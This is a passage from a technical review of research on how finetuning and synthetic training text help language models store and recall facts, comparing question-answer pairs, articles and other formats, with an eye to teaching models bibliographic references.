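Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task, it would encode 99 percent of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66 percent (0.9⁴). The passages, which average about 116 words, also give clues that may help a model guess.

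Gemini 3 Pro encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, recall fell from 84.6 to 63.3 percent. Written reasoning helped most with the obscure facts. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 percent of those they had not encoded. This supports the idea that extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 retrieve references it had already stored.

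Models probably encode scholarly references much less completely than facts from Wikipedia. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is a prominent source in training data, but little-cited papers were almost absent from the training text that Zhong and colleagues searched.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were harder when models had to produce the answer but not when they could choose it from a list. They conclude that models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that a list puts the answer in the prompt, so the model can work forward from it. If one option is the title of the swift paper, a model that has learned only who wrote that paper can check whether the names match those in the question.

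### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

When a model fails on a reworded request, it may have learned the fact weakly, or it may not have learned how to answer that kind of request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these explanations by training in stages. Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and fictional countries with fictional capitals.

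In the first stage, one copy of the model read 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy read the same facts as statements and in four other forms: a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies read exactly the same text about 1,000 new countries, all of it in statements. Jang and colleagues then tested both on 300 of the new countries. Apart from the training sentence, neither copy had seen any of the test forms:

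| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (training sentence) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: (list item) | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, so the difference must come from the first stage. Even when Jang and colleagues repeated the statements more, making the second stage four times as long, the statements-only copy still scored 0 on the list form.

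The list form is barely "unseen", because it differs from the first-stage label form only by a hyphen at the start. The two forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the first-stage forms improved much less. The model seems to have learned to handle requests similar to those it was trained on, rather than requests in general.

#### How few examples are enough

In another test, the first stage contained only statements. In the second, Jang and colleagues wrote a share of the new facts in the five forms and left the rest as statements:

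| Share of facts written in the five forms | List item | The capital of X: |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 5%, reworded as statements instead | 0.3% | 6.2% |

In training, the 300 tested countries appeared only in statements, except in the 100 percent row, and no country appeared in either of the two tested forms. At 5 percent, the model had seen about 50 other countries in the five forms, which was enough for it to give more than a third of the tested capitals as list items. Those examples included none of the tested countries, so they must have taught the model how to get from a request of this kind to a fact it had learned from a statement.

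The first-stage answers did not have to be true. When Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital in the first stage, the model later answered 63.9 percent of the list requests about new countries correctly. After a first stage about currencies, it answered 90.0 percent correctly. The two datasets differed in more than their content, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of practice is better.

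The weak result for reworded statements is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results. They reworded every biography, while Jang and colleagues reworded only 5 percent of the facts and none of those they tested. The models also failed for different reasons. The model trained on unvaried biographies had not linked most details to the person's name, so later training on questions about other people could not help. In Jang's statements, the country's name was right next to the answer, and the model linked the two but could not use the link when the request ended differently.

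#### The last words of the request

The statements-only copy was very sensitive to how a request ended. It never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly but completed "- Capital of X is" correctly 94.8 percent of the time. Putting 30 unrelated tokens before the request made little difference.

Jang and colleagues traced this to the activations at the last token before the answer. When they replaced the list form's activations with those from the training sentence, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. Activations from a sentence about a different country worked almost as well (95.1 percent), so these activations can't have supplied the answer. Ruscio and Thompson's swaps worked only between prompts for the same question, perhaps because their trivia questions had less in common.

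The same activations also matter during training. Jang and colleagues trained the statements-only copy on the usual statements, but shifted its activations before each answer toward those that other request forms produce. When they tested it without any shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 10.0 percent after training with random shifts of the same size and 2.4 percent after training with no shift. The model had apparently tied each capital to the activations present when it learned the fact.

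#### What this could mean for references

A model that has learned the swift paper's authors from a sentence might fail to give them in a BibTeX entry, where the names follow "author = {". If Jang's results also apply to references, training on entries for other papers could teach it this format, and developers would not need to write every new record in every format. But the experiments used short answers, and a reference has several long fields.

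Models trained differently may also need less practice. Without any training on request forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B already gave 60.3 percent of the capitals in the list form, compared with 4.8 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. For Calderon's 13 models, questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording were no easier than natural rephrasings. Finished assistants have probably practiced ordinary questions enough, so any failures of this kind are more likely with unusual formats or in base models finetuned on plain statements.

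## Question-and-answer pairs compared with articles and other formats

A model can learn a fact from a sentence and still fail to state it when a request is unfamiliar, so the format of training data may matter as much as its content. Early researchers of knowledge injection, or training a model to state facts it did not know before, paid little attention to format. They usually trained models on articles and tested them with questions. The poor results seemed to confirm a common belief that finetuning can teach a model a style but not new facts.

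### The belief that finetuning teaches only style

Stack Overflow told developers in *a brief summary of language model finetuning* (2024) that a small dataset is enough to teach a style or an output format, but that new knowledge takes a lot of data. In *Dissecting learning and forgetting in language model finetuning*, Zhang and Wu found that training on specialist text mainly changed which topics and styles a model was likely to produce, and that learning facts accounted for only a small part of the change.

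The best-known evidence comes from a Microsoft study, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. They used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. They then split the articles into pieces of 256 tokens and finetuned each model on them with ordinary next-token prediction. In a second version, they added ten paraphrases of each piece. For comparison, they gave the models no finetuning and put the passages most similar to each question into the prompt.

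| Model | No training | Trained on articles | Trained on articles and paraphrases | Passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the articles alone added at most 5.5 percentage points, and Llama 2 fell below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three models, and accuracy rose with each one. Retrieval still did far better. It also beat finetuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on established subjects such as anatomy and prehistory, usually by smaller margins.

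The comparison favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage, so a search that found the passage put the answer in the prompt. The training also lasted at most five passes through the data. Most importantly, Ovadia and colleagues never trained a model on questions and answers, although they suggested that supervised training might improve their results. Their experiment showed that brief training on article text adds little knowledge, but people came to use it as support for a broader belief.

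### The same facts in five formats

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) investigated why finetuning works for style but fails for facts. They first tried a typical example of each on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For style, they finetuned copies of the model on conversations in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic. Another model matched the copies' responses to the right tones 96.3 percent of the time. For facts, they finetuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. When tested on details from the articles, such as the heat index in a Philippine town on a particular day, it answered only 11 percent of questions correctly.

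These two tasks differ in more than whether they involve style or fact. A tone involves very little information and no numbers, and the training conversations looked like the test. The main experiment therefore separately varied the number, kind and subject of the facts, the training format, and the test.

The researchers invented facts in pairs that could not both be true. For example, a fictional Swiss referee had issued either 317 yellow cards or 305. The researchers chose one fact from each pair at random, so a model could not know the right answer before training. Every format had about 10,000 characters of text per fact, or about 200,000 for a set of 20 facts about one subject.

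| Format | Example of a user's request | Fact in the model's reply | Examples per 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "How many authors has Nadeem Faraz publicly cited as influences on his writing?" | 10 authors | 777 |
| Longer conversation | "Do you know how many times she's been interviewed?" (after an earlier question about the same woman) | 92 interviews | 430 |
| Role-play | A question to "Dr. Chamberlin" about enrollment in "your modal logic seminar" | 32 students | 677 |
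| Reasoning | "How many individual meetings with parliamentarians" a diplomat might aim for | An invented diplomat met 107, which supports an estimate of 100 to 110 | 340 |
| Article | "Tell me about encountering *Ephedra khinganica* in its natural habitat." | The shrub grows in 142 valleys, one detail in a long description | 100 |

In this experiment, the "articles" were article-style replies to a user's request, so they had the same chat layout as the question-and-answer pairs. A difference in results between the two formats therefore can't come from that layout alone.

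The researchers finetuned about 700 copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, using LoRA. They tested each copy with six kinds of task: direct questions, casually worded questions, role-play questions, articles with blanks to fill in, articles cut off mid-sentence, and problems that required reasoning with the fact. They kept only items that a model could solve when the facts were in its prompt, so failures were unlikely to come from unanswerable items.

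Question-and-answer pairs were the best training format, or close to it, on every test except reasoning. They even beat articles when the test was to fill a blank in an article. Models trained on articles did poorly on every test, especially on direct questions. Training on reasoning problems gave the best results on the reasoning test, though accuracy was still fairly low, and it gave worse results on direct questions. Both sizes of Gemini showed the same patterns.

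Numbers were consistently harder to learn than categorical facts, such as which museum had displayed a fossil. The gap was particularly wide after training on articles. Wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were often far from the true value. In one case, a model gave the number of donors to a campaign as 912 instead of 578.

Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the text grew in proportion. Models learned facts about a character they were supposed to play about as easily as facts about the outside world, which undermines the idea that finetuning treats style and knowledge as separate. The Wikipedia task combined several conditions that make learning harder, including many facts, many numbers and an unhelpful format.

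### Why questions worked better

Part of the advantage comes from the match between training and test formats. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab found that accuracy was generally highest when the two were similar. Jang and colleagues measured the same effect at the level of single words. They gave a model trained only on statements sixteen forms of request and counted how many of the statement's last words each form repeated just before the answer. Accuracy was 2 percent with one repeated word, 42 percent with two, 59 percent with three and 97 percent with four.

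A match between training and test formats can't explain the results on article blanks, because the articles resembled that test more closely than the questions did. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab suspect that models have trouble reaching a fact buried in a long text. A direct question and its answer pair one subject with one fact, so training on them strengthens the link between the two. In the article about the shrub, the number of valleys comes after the altitude, rainfall and temperature, and the article contains more than a dozen other figures. A model might not link any one of them to the plant's name, as happened with Allen-Zhu and Li's unvaried biographies.

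The formats may also have differed in how often they stated each fact. The 777 question-and-answer pairs gave each of the 20 facts about 39 questions. The same amount of text made 100 articles, where how often a fact appeared depended on how many facts each article included. The researchers describe the density of information as roughly similar across formats, but the same amount of text could still repeat a fact more often in one format than in another.

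The training questions may also have resembled the test questions. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained Llama 2 7B on 117 recent news articles plus rewritten versions of them. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, question-and-answer versions worked better than prose versions, but GPT-4o had also written the test questions. When Llama 2 did its own rewriting, the two kinds worked equally well. The advantage of questions can therefore depend on which model writes them. This doesn't prove that similar wording caused the advantage with GPT-4o, because Llama 2 may have written poorer questions.

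Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab acknowledge that their direct questions may overlap, since there are few ways to ask for one number. Their casually worded questions reduce this risk. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) raises a related concern, that finetuning on questions may improve scores by teaching an answer format or a shortcut. That can't explain most of the correct numbers here, because a model can't learn how many yellow cards a fictional referee issued from the answer format alone.

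The size of the advantage could differ in current models. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, and all the training used LoRA rather than full finetuning. The researchers trained on the small datasets for 100 passes, many more than most documents get in pretraining. They trained only one model for each of the larger datasets, so the decline from 20 to 4,000 facts is less certain than the comparison of formats at 20 facts.

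### Facts that no question covers

A question-and-answer pair teaches only the fact it covers, and a model that writes questions from an article may leave many facts out. *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with six Wikipedia articles about sports tournaments, five of them held after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. The researchers first had GPT-4 write questions and answers about each section until they were ten times as long as the section. They estimated that about 20 percent of the facts still had no question, while one fact had more than 25.

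They then split the articles into single facts and had GPT-4 write ten questions about each. They finetuned GPT-4 on both kinds of dataset, at three sizes. With questions for every fact, accuracy rose fairly consistently from one to five to ten questions per fact. When the amount of questions was instead based on section length, adding more sometimes barely helped. On the college basketball article, doubling the questions from five to ten times the section's length raised accuracy by only 1 percent of its previous value.

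The choice of test questions can hide this problem. Mecklenburg and colleagues first tested the models trained on question sets of a target length by asking more questions written the same way, which tended to skip the same facts. They then used a test that covered every fact. For the models whose training questions totaled five times the article's length, scores on the five new tournaments were 13 to 37 percent lower on the second test.

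Questions for every fact also produced about twice as much training text at each size, so the study can't show that they work better for the same amount of text. Neither method beat retrieval on any of the six articles. The case for covering every fact is still strong, because a model can't learn a new fact that its training data omits.

Training on the documents as well as on questions and answers can fill some of the gaps. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to reproduce documents from an opening passage, a summary or a short instruction. They then trained the models on questions and answers, and merged the new weights with the original ones to restore general abilities. They tested the models on new questions about the same documents, without showing them the text. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was on average 3.6 percentage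 points higher than after training on questions and answers alone. The clearest gain was for the small model Qwen3-4B, from 42.4 to 50.5 percent.

Longer training accounts for some of this gain. When Kou and colleagues trained on questions alone for the same number of tokens, accuracy on one dataset rose by 4.4 and 4.9 points for the two models, but it did not rise on the other dataset. Documents probably help most when the training questions don't cover every fact in the test. In the Gemini experiment they did, so articles could not help in this way.

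*Autolearn* (2026) suggests that although training on questions works better for facts that are new to a model, plain text may better preserve facts it already partly knows. On a question about keratin, for example, accuracy was 90 percent after training on plain text and 68 percent after training on questions. The comparison used only a few questions.

### Questions first, documents later

Practice questions can help a model learn new facts even if the questions are not about those facts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They kept 256 articles for the test and never trained the models on questions about them. For practice, they used another 1,720 film articles with about five questions each. An answer counted as correct only if it matched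 the expected answer exactly.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice articles and questions, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

Adding a first stage with only practice questions raised the smaller model's score further, to 48.1 percent. With the right article in the prompt, the two models scored 72.2 and 78.2 percent without any training, well above even the best training method.

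Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller model on the test articles until it could predict almost every word, yet it answered little more than a quarter of the questions. They attribute this to the way articles express facts. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* names the editor in a sentence that does not mention the film, so to answer a question about the film's editor, a model has to link the name to a title that appeared much earlier. Practice with questions may prepare a model to form such links when it trains on new articles.

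In another version, the researchers trained on the articles but gave words that appeared in the answers twice the weight of other words. Accuracy barely changed, which makes it less likely that question-and-answer pairs work only because they contain less irrelevant text.

The order of training explains only part of the result. With one pass through the practice material, the smaller model scored 33.3 percent, not far above the 30.3 percent for the usual order. With three passes, it scored 45.4 percent. The researchers also compared placing each practice question before or after its article. When they repeated each item three times in a row, questions first gave 38.2 percent and articles first gave 27.2 percent. The order mattered much less when they cycled through the whole set three times, which gave 45.9 percent with questions first and 43.2 percent with articles first.

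The benefit carried over to other topics. After practice on subjects other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9 percent on the film questions, compared with 23.6 percent when practice came last. Jang and colleagues also found later that a model can learn a form of request from one set of facts and use it for another.

### Tasks in which the prompt contains the fact

A structured format such as JSON, which stores information in labeled fields, looks much like a bibliographic record. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, tested it against three other formats. They wrote 126 facts about events in 2024 as questions, as sentences with a blank, as French sentences to translate into English, and as sentences to convert into JSON. They finetuned a separate copy of each model on each version and tested all the copies with reworded questions:

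| Model | Questions | Blanks | Translation | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 56% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% | 40% | 14% | 23% |
| Average | 53% | 34% | 16% | 20% |

Most models scored 5 to 10 percent before training, so some copies had learned almost nothing from the JSON task. Larger models retained more. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy after training on questions rose from 38 percent with 1.5 billion weights to 72 percent with 72 billion.

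*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* attributes the differences to how much understanding each task requires. A more direct explanation is that only some of the prompts contain the fact. In translation and conversion, the prompt contains it, so a model can produce the right output without storing anything. In the question task, the prompt lacks the answer, so the model can reduce its errors only by storing the answer in its weights. Fill-in-the-blank prompts also leave out the answer, but the rest of the sentence gives clues that a later question may not contain.

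The experiment tested converting a complete sentence into JSON, so it does not show that JSON itself is a bad format for learning. If a reference task gave the model only a title and required it to produce the remaining fields, the task would be much closer to answering a question.

The copies trained on questions did much worse when the test required using a fact in a broader context. They scored only 21 to 30 percent on human-written questions of this kind. This fits the low reasoning scores in the Gemini experiment.

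### One reference written in several formats

Researchers still use question-based training for scientific papers. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes experiments that train models on questions about the contents of individual papers in language processing and biomedicine, then test them closed-book. But none of the studies compared here trained models on bibliographic records, so what follows is an inference from other kinds of fact.

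Suppose the invented paper on swifts appeared in 2019 in an equally invented journal, *Annals of City Birds*, volume 14, pages 233–247. Its record could take these forms:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | Which journal published "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts"? *Annals of City Birds*. |
| Longer conversation | After a question about who wrote the paper, the user asks when it came out. 2019. |
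| Role-play | Dr. Lindqvist, who wrote your paper on urban swifts with you? Omar Haddad. |
| Article | In 2019, Petra Lindqvist and Omar Haddad described how swifts choose nests in *Annals of City Birds* (volume 14, pages 233–247). |
| Reasoning | Could a 2018 review have cited Lindqvist and Haddad's swift paper? Probably not, because it appeared in 2019. |
| Blank | Petra Lindqvist and ____ wrote "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts". |
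| Conversion | The prompt gives the full reference in a sentence, and the model rewrites it as a BibTeX entry. |
| Entry from a title | The prompt gives only the title, and the model writes the whole BibTeX entry. |

The findings support asking direct questions about every field, in several wordings. Covering every fact should be easier for a record than for a news article, because a record already lists its facts. The set should also include questions that give the authors and topic and ask for the title, since a model may not learn the reverse link by itself. Writing entries from a title would give the model practice in producing a complete reference. Conversion is the least promising format, because the prompt already contains all the names and numbers.

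Volume and page numbers should be among the hardest fields because they are numbers. If the errors resemble those in the Gemini experiment, a model might give pages 187–201 instead of 233–247, and a reader would have no reason to doubt either range. A DOI should also be difficult. The year may be easier because few years are plausible for any paper. In one test by Jang and colleagues, a model that had learned facts only as statements got 34.4 percent of birth years right in an unfamiliar list form, but at most 3.8 percent of capitals, currencies, populations and founders.

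The journal should be easier to learn than the page numbers, because it resembles the categorical facts that Gemini learned well and many papers share the same journal. It is harder to predict how well a model would learn author names, which are not numbers but have to be recalled as a complete list. The closest result is from Jang and colleagues, whose model gave 98.9 percent of the founders of organizations in the list form after practice with other forms of request. Those were short single answers, so the result is weak evidence about a paper with eight authors.

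The number of papers could be a bigger obstacle than the choice of format. If authors, year, journal, volume, pages and DOI count as six facts, the largest dataset in the Gemini experiment would cover fewer than 700 papers, and accuracy had already fallen at that size. At 10,000 characters per fact, each paper would need 60,000 characters of training text, and a collection of 100,000 papers would need 6 billion characters.

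## How variety and volume of training text affect learning

The Gemini experiment compared training formats using about 10,000 characters of text per fact, and question-and-answer pairs usually performed best. But a language model can generate far more text than that from a single document, and with enough text, question-and-answer pairs alone are no longer the best format.

### How one document becomes many

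Researchers call such output synthetic text. A generator model receives the source document in its prompt and rewrites the content in some new form. Another model, often a copy of the generator, then trains on the results. The four common methods would treat the invented paper on swifts like this:

| Method | What the generator has to do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Retell the document in other words, keeping every name, date and place | Lindqvist and Haddad's 2019 paper dealt with where urban swifts nest. |
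| Questions | List every question the document can answer, with the answers | Who wrote the paper with Petra Lindqvist? Omar Haddad. |
| Linked-entity notes (EntiGraph) | Explain how two or three things in the document are related | A note on Omar Haddad and *Annals of City Birds* |
| Study strategies (Active Reading) | Suggest ways to learn this document, then carry one out | A timeline of swift research with the paper under 2019 |

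Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, designed EntiGraph because paraphrases of the same document soon resemble one another. EntiGraph prompts a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to explain how two or three of them relate. A document with n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. The swift record has seven items (two authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages), which makes 21 pairs and 35 triples. An article with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

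Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of notes. They trained Llama 3 8B on the notes and tested it closed-book on 4,609 multiple-choice questions. Each doubling of the amount of notes raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Training on the full set gave the model 80 percent of the improvement it would have gained from having the source documents available. Models trained on the original texts or on paraphrases did much worse. Each question named the article and its author, so the test did not measure whether the model could recall an author's name.

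In Active Reading, a model generates its own strategies for studying a particular document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then applies each one separately (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*). In a version aimed at a specific test, the model is prompted as if it were preparing for a trivia competition. It lists questions that cover the whole document and then writes a study strategy for each.

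### Active Reading with four billion words

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles and tested it on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure questions that those articles answer. They ran a second test, FinanceBench, on companies' financial filings. For each method they generated 3.5 to 4 billion words and trained for 20,000 steps. SimpleWikiQA draws on roughly 6,000 articles, about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia, so each method generated more than half a million words per article.

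| Training | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, for a specific test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
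| All methods combined | 66.7% | 64.5% | 26.1% |
| No training, documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

More training text helped little without variety. A model trained repeatedly on the original documents answered only 16 percent of the Wikipedia questions. Adding paraphrases stopped helping early. Training on questions worked well in smaller amounts but also leveled off, while results from Active Reading were still improving at four billion words.

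On SimpleWikiQA, the model trained with Active Reading scored about as well as the untrained model did with the right articles in its prompt. That is a low standard, because the untrained model was a base model with 8 billion weights. A 70-billion-weight assistant scored 90.6 percent with the same articles.

Mecklenburg and colleagues' questions had left facts out, but when Lin and colleagues checked 100 test questions, their synthetic questions covered the answers slightly better than any other method did, so omitted facts don't explain why those questions did worse. Active Reading's text was more varied, as its texts about one document had far fewer word sequences in common than the paraphrases or the questions did. Variety is therefore a plausible cause of its better results, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as how much explanation accompanies each fact.

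#### Adding more documents

The gains shrank when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training data. Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially with 4 and 16 times as many articles. In a later run, a model was asked who won an award in 2010 and answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A model trained on many records could similarly give one paper another paper's volume number.

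Lin and colleagues restored the lost accuracy by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text and raising the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, by a factor of 30. Accuracy recovered even when text about the tested articles made up only 2.5 percent of the training data. The researchers do not know why the ordinary text helped.

They then generated a trillion tokens from all six million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article, and trained a model called WikiExpert on them. It correctly answered 23.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, up from 7.3 percent before the training. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1 percent. This is a large gain for a small model, but WikiExpert still failed on more than three quarters of the questions.

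### Mixing questions with documents

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared all four methods on the 265 texts that Yang and colleagues had used. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens, more than 400 times the length of the source texts.

When the 8-billion-weight model generated its own training text, questions taught it more per token than any kind of document. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite. Han and colleagues suspect that the answers explain the difference, because theirs included a short explanation and Lin's were as brief as possible. When Han and colleagues left out the explanations, accuracy was poor. Lin's experiment may therefore understate how much questions can teach. But Han's test asked the model to explain its choice before answering, which would favor training on explanations. A question about a co-author's name needs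 no explanation, so including one in training could help less there.

A larger generator with 70 billion parameters improved the documents but barely improved the questions, so the two became about equally effective. All four methods still leveled off, and the best was about 4.6 percent below retrieval's accuracy.

Performance did not level off with an equal mixture of questions and Active Reading documents. It matched retrieval at 350 million tokens and reached 67.0 percent at 700 million, compared with 65.3 percent for retrieval. Mixing three kinds of documents had helped very little, so the benefit came from combining documents with questions.

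Han and colleagues think documents mainly supply facts, while questions also teach the model how to recall them. To test this, they mixed documents about the tested stories with questions about medical records. The mixture worked better than the documents alone, although the medical questions contained no relevant facts. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still. Jiang's practice questions about other films helped in the same way.

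The researchers improved the documents further by adding one line to the generator's instructions, telling it to focus on a particular question. They call this Focal Rewriting. It spreads the documents over more topics, and it raised accuracy on the stories to 68.2 percent. They tested the complete recipe with two models on three collections:

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
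| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The FinanceBench test had only 150 questions, so its differences amount to five to seven questions. QuALITY suits training unusually well because a question about a character's motives may depend on passages spread over a whole story, and the retrieval system supplied only eight excerpts. These results are weak evidence that training could beat retrieval for references, because a bibliographic record is short and one database lookup returns all of it.

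Han and colleagues estimate that larger models need less training text to match retrieval. A 14-billion-weight model would need 102 times as many tokens as the source, and a 1.7-billion-weight model would need 813 times as many. The researchers extrapolated both figures from runs of at most 88 million tokens, about 55 times the source.

Each training text carried a label with the title and author of its source, and accuracy was lower without these labels in preliminary tests. A passage that never names its subject gives the model nothing to link the facts to, as with the sentence about the film editor in the article on *Oppenheimer*.

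### One repeated sentence or 24 examples

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared repetition with variety on a much smaller scale. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model trained either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 examples that included rewordings, questions, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

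Some test questions asked for the fact directly, and others required the model to use it, such as by deciding whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The researchers graded every answer both strictly, requiring the right conclusion, and leniently, also accepting answers that stated the fact but drew the wrong conclusion. After repetition, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above the strict one, so the models could often state a fact but not use it. After varied training, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

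To check whether the varied examples helped only because they spelled out consequences like those in the test, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 examples that only asked for the fact or reworded it. For the same length of training, the difference between the two grades was 27.4 points after repetition and 5.4 after training on these examples. Varied wording was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

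However, repetition did well on direct questions, and a request for a reference is a direct question, so a repeated record might be enough for a single new paper. The difference was larger when the models learned twenty facts in a row. At the end, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1 percent with repeated statements and 46 percent with varied examples. In a separate experiment, how well the model remembered an earlier fact depended on how it learned the later ones, and the earlier fact's own training format had no clear effect. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied training did, so the advantage of varied training may come partly from its smaller weight changes.

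### Learning from probabilities instead of fixed answers

The wording of training text can also interfere with learning the facts. If a training answer begins "Petra Lindqvist", ordinary finetuning raises the probability that the model starts with "Petra" and lowers the probability of every other opening, including equally good ones such as "The authors are". As a result, some of the training teaches the model to copy a style.

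Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, avoid this by using two copies of one model. The teacher has the source document in its prompt and the student does not. Both process the same question and answer, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token of the answer. The quantity to minimize at each token is

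Σ T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree. Where the document makes no difference to the next token, the student therefore has little to change.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on questions about roughly 200 documents from each of four sources: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and Reddit. The table gives the average accuracy across the four:

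| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.6% |
| Training on the documents | 46.5% |
| Questions with fixed answers | 80.7% |
| Questions with the teacher's probabilities | 88.4% |
| Retrieval | 89.2% |

The two methods that train on questions used the same 30 training questions for every test question. Training on fixed answers took about 200 questions to match the result of training on the teacher's probabilities with 20. A larger version of the method, which covered more of the facts, averaged 90.5 percent, slightly above retrieval.

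The advantage may be smaller for references. Once a teacher with the record in its prompt has begun a BibTeX entry, almost every token has only one correct value, so the teacher's probabilities add little to the fixed answer. O'Neill and colleagues found no advantage in their sequence of twenty facts. Three versions of training from a teacher kept 13 to 31 percent accuracy on earlier facts, compared with 46 percent for training on fixed answers with varied wording.

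#### Which model should write the text

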